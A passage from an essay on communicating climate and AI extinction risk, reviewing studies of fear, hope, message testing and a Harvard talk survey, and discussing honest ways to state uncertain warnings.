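One mundane explanation is that people ran out of time. The gloomy message and the others that reduced tree planting were among the slowest to complete, so someone who had signed up for a 15-minute survey may have had less patience left for searching through numbers. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each message took, five of the shorter ones were associated with more tree planting than the control text. But some of the negative effects remained, and the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

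People may also have decided that planting a tree was futile. This would fit the theory from the first section that fear leads to action only when people think they can avert the danger. Some made-up numbers show how the same message could then have opposite effects. Suppose a woman acts on climate change only if the seriousness of the problem, multiplied by how much she thinks the action helps, exceeds the effort required.

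| | Seriousness | How much it helps | Seriousness × help | Effort | Does she do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting, before the message | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Planting, after | 14 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 4.5 | No |
| Sharing, before | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.5 | No |
| Sharing, after | 14 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | Yes |

The message may make the problem seem more serious, so a reader shares a tip. It may also make a few trees seem too few to matter, so she stops planting them. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but leave it to future research.

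A third possibility is that people who agreed to share the tip felt they had already done enough. The data give this little support, because in every group those who were willing to share planted more trees than those who were not. That doesn't quite rule it out, since people who care about the climate tend to do more of both, which could hide the effect.

The tree task was also better at detecting harm than benefit. More than half of the people who read the control text completed all eight pages, which limited how much a message could increase participation. The experiment didn't measure activism either. A frightening message might make someone less interested in planting trees but more interested in joining a protest.

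Even experts struggle to predict what a message will do. In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to predict the results among the American participants. The academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting. It seems wise to be sceptical of anyone who is sure that fear paralyses or motivates people, unless they have tested the message on the action they care about.

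### Is good news any better?

In 2014, global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) examined whether hearing about such progress would motivate people to help. In their main experiment, summarised by the website Desdemona Despair, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about how fast the world was reducing its emissions.

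People who read the optimistic message felt less at risk and less distressed than those who read the pessimistic one, but they were less motivated to help. The researchers found more complacency among them, but no sign that good news made people feel more capable of solving the problem, which they had considered possible.

This doesn't support telling people that they are doomed. The pessimistic message was about slow progress, and someone can read that without concluding that progress is impossible. Readers of the optimistic message may also have reasonably concluded that, if emissions had already stopped growing, somebody seemed to be dealing with the problem.

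News of progress might have a different effect if it showed that ordinary people had caused the progress. One of the 11 messages in the 63-country experiment said there was still "a window of opportunity" and gave examples of success, including the repair of the ozone layer and protests that had led five American states to build a charging network for electric cars. This message increased belief in climate change even among sceptics, and support for climate policies among people who already believed in climate change to some degree. Like the others, it didn't increase tree planting.

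### Two kinds of hope

Maria Ojala, a psychologist at Örebro University, similarly distinguished between kinds of hope. Constructive hope, as Leite and colleagues summarise it, is confidence that people can limit climate change by acting together. Hope based on denial comes from thinking the problem is exaggerated or will go away by itself. Someone with either kind could tell a pollster they feel hopeful.

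In 2012 Ojala published a study of 723 Swedish teenagers and 381 young adults. Terra Daily's *Tom Rivett-Carnac describes stubborn optimism as grit* (2026) reports that in both groups, those with more constructive hope did more for the environment and those with more hope based on denial did less. Among the teenagers, hope based on denial predicted less action even after Ojala accounted for other factors.

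Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a study that measured two kinds of hope and two kinds of doubt and related them to things like signing petitions and supporting limits on emissions.

| Belief | Example from the study | Link with political action |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | "humanity will rise to the occasion" | More |
| Constructive doubt | "most people are unwilling to take individual action" | More |
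| False hope | "nature will take care of it" | Less |
| Fatalistic doubt | "you can't fight Mother Nature" | Less |

People with the two beliefs at the bottom of the table have opposite moods, but both groups think the outcome doesn't depend on humans, like Dev and Ben, the imaginary fatalists from the first section. Both constructive beliefs leave people something to do. So a communicator should probably worry less about whether an audience leaves cheerful or gloomy than about whether it leaves thinking that people's choices matter.

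Constructive hope may still do less to change behaviour than its supporters expect. In 2024, Ojala and Jala Rizeq compared worry and hope among 277 young people in Sweden and 134 in Qatar. According to Terra Daily, those who worried more tended to behave in more climate-friendly ways in both countries (correlations of 0.57 and 0.36). In Qatar, hope had a weaker link with behaviour than worry did (0.29), and it seemed to matter only among people who were already very worried. In Sweden, hope had no significant link with behaviour, but more hopeful people were more satisfied with life. So hope could be worth encouraging for people's own sake, even if it doesn't get them to do more for the climate.

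None of these studies of hope was an experiment, so they don't show that giving people constructive hope would change their behavior. The 2024 study also measured each feeling with only one question. The findings can still help researchers choose which messages to test.

### Telling people what works

Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, ran an experiment that tried to change people's beliefs about what works. They assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 exercises or to none. Some learned how much various actions would reduce emissions, from a text or a quiz with feedback. Others calculated their carbon footprint or listed ways greener habits would benefit them personally. In other exercises, people imagined either a bad future after the world failed to act or a good one after it succeeded.

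The researchers say that, unlike in the 63-country experiment, they found exercises that motivated people to share information and to act without making other outcomes worse. That is encouraging, but they mainly measured what people intended to do and how much people thought it would help. The gloomy message in the earlier experiment also did well at first, but not when people were asked to do some work.

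Sinclair and colleagues also point out that people tend to prefer actions that achieve little, such as recycling, to ones that achieve more, such as flying less. A message that just tells people to "do something" may therefore lead them to spend their effort on actions that achieve little.

Correcting a false belief doesn't necessarily change behaviour either. In the 63-country experiment, one group guessed what percentage of people in their country saw climate change as a global emergency, which many people underestimate, and then saw the real figure (65% in the United States). The correction had no effect on their own beliefs, support for policies or willingness to share the tip, and it reduced tree planting before the researchers adjusted for time.

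A correction about extinction might have a larger effect, because it concerns the person's own future. A teenager who learns that climate change almost certainly won't kill everyone might decide that campaigning is worthwhile after all, or might relax and forget about the problem. A trial would need to measure both distress and action, because the correction could improve one and worsen the other.

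### Do warnings about extinction from AI distract people?

By contrast, critics of AI warnings worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that disputes this view, quotes a *Nature* editorial that said "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for discussion of "actual risks" instead.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. People then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated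 how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

Headlines about extinction made people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third). This effect is fairly small, but people saw only five headlines.

The results for immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, were mixed. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought these harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That would support the critics, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run. In the third, larger experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. Every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

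So it seems people can worry about extinction without worrying less about deepfakes. But the critics are also concerned about politicians, journalists and funders, who have limited time and money. A minister who spends a summit on extinction can't spend the same hours on biased hiring software. These experiments don't settle whether governments are distracted, because people can rate both dangers highly on a questionnaire without having to choose between them.

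### Which warnings about AI would get people to act?

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare messages about AI for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which was the least.

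Messages about jobs scored highest overall, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last, ranking worst or second worst in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 put them fourth of the six. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, and hope that the resulting pressure will lead to laws that also reduce the larger risks.

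They suggest that talk of extinction fails because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how quickly things can grow, and have no personal experience of anything like an AI takeover. These explanations are plausible, but the message test didn't examine them.

The test also can't show that warnings about extinction have no effect, because it only ranks messages against each other. Even if all six themes persuaded people to sign a petition, one of them would still come last. And with only three messages per theme, one bad message can sharply lower a theme's average, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health. Finally, people chose between messages but didn't sign or join anything. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

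A larger problem is that a law against one harm may do nothing about another. Rules on how chatbots talk to children could be well worth having and still let a company build a system that nobody can control. The strategy works only if public pressure leads to something broader, such as independent testing of the most powerful systems.

Some climate campaigners give similar advice. CleanTechnica's *Fixing climate communications* (2026) describes a report, based on six years of testing, which found that climate messages had become too complex, too extreme and too global. The messages that did best linked climate change directly to people's health or money. People can also check a claim about their insurance bill more easily than one about the end of the world.

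### An evening at Harvard

People may respond differently when they hear the whole argument. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from broad ranges, and the median moved up only one range, from "40–60%" to "60–80%".

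Newcomers changed their minds most.

| How familiar people already were with the topic | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderately | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The newcomers may have learned something the others already knew, or they may have been easier to persuade because they hadn't heard the best counterarguments. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and the 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were two people.

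This is weak evidence about the general public. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title aren't typical, and their estimates were already ten times the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers that used nearly the same question. The study had no control group that heard a different talk. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have raised their answers because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who wanted them to. Soares and Kestin also ran the study themselves.

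The audience at the event didn't seem to become fatalistic. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, and a fatalist would have little reason to agree with that. The question about probability may have helped, because it asked people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Someone who answers 70% may still think the risk would be far lower if governments stepped in.

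### How to warn people without misstating the risk

A good warning gives the estimate and how uncertain it is. "AI has a 10% chance of killing us all" leaves out who thinks so, by when, and whether the figure includes outcomes that people would survive. Admitting uncertainty may also help the speaker. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, a plan for an American experiment, notes that stating scientific uncertainty seems to increase trust in science on average, although some studies found the opposite.

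A warning should also distinguish extinction from lesser harm. This matters most for climate change, where lesser harm is nearly certain and extinction is very unlikely. Someone who hears only about extinction may dismiss the whole subject after learning that experts don't expect it.

Finally, it helps to name an action that works and say who has to take it. There are many such actions for climate change, from closing coal plants to flying less. Naming one is harder for AI, but forecasters who disagreed about the size of the risk agreed that slower progress would reduce it.

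Here is how two common warnings might change:

- "Climate change will wipe us out by 2100 and it's too late to stop it" could become "Hardly any specialists expect climate change to kill everyone this century. But current policies could lead to about 2.8°C of warming, which would do terrible harm, and faster cuts in emissions would prevent some of it."
- "AI is going to kill us all" could become "Experts disagree enormously about whether AI could kill everyone. The typical AI researcher in one large survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and superforecasters usually give much lower figures. Slower development would probably make it safer, and governments could require that."

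The new versions are longer and less exciting, and fewer people might share them. But if the results of the 63-country experiment apply here, shares are a poor measure of how much work people will do.

### Is it dishonest to soften a true warning?

Suppose an AI researcher believes there is a 70% chance that AI will kill everyone within three years. Telling her to talk about jobs because the public prefers that topic seems like asking her to hide a danger to avoid upsetting people. If she is right, her listeners need to know, however much it upsets them, because they may want to change their plans as well as their votes.

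This is a good objection to understating the risk. Neither she nor a campaigner should misstate their estimate, whether to keep people calm or to get their attention. But the advice above doesn't require her to change her number. She can say 70%, explain why, and add that most specialists give much lower figures. Leaving that out would mislead people too, since they would naturally assume that an expert's estimate is typical.

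Choosing what to emphasise is harder to judge. Every speaker leaves things out, and a campaigner who cares about jobs can honestly talk to factory workers about jobs. But she deceives them if she talks about jobs only to win support for a law she wants for another reason, and lets them think jobs are her motive. Anyone who follows Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy while mainly fearing extinction should be willing to say so when asked. Keeping quiet is also a practical risk, because opponents could draw attention to the hidden motive.

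Hopeful messages can also be dishonest. A speaker who ends a grim talk by saying that the switch to clean energy is unstoppable may send people home happier, but governments could still slow or reverse it. A speaker who knows of no effective action should admit it rather than invent one, while making clear that "I don't know what would work" is a much weaker claim than "nothing would work".
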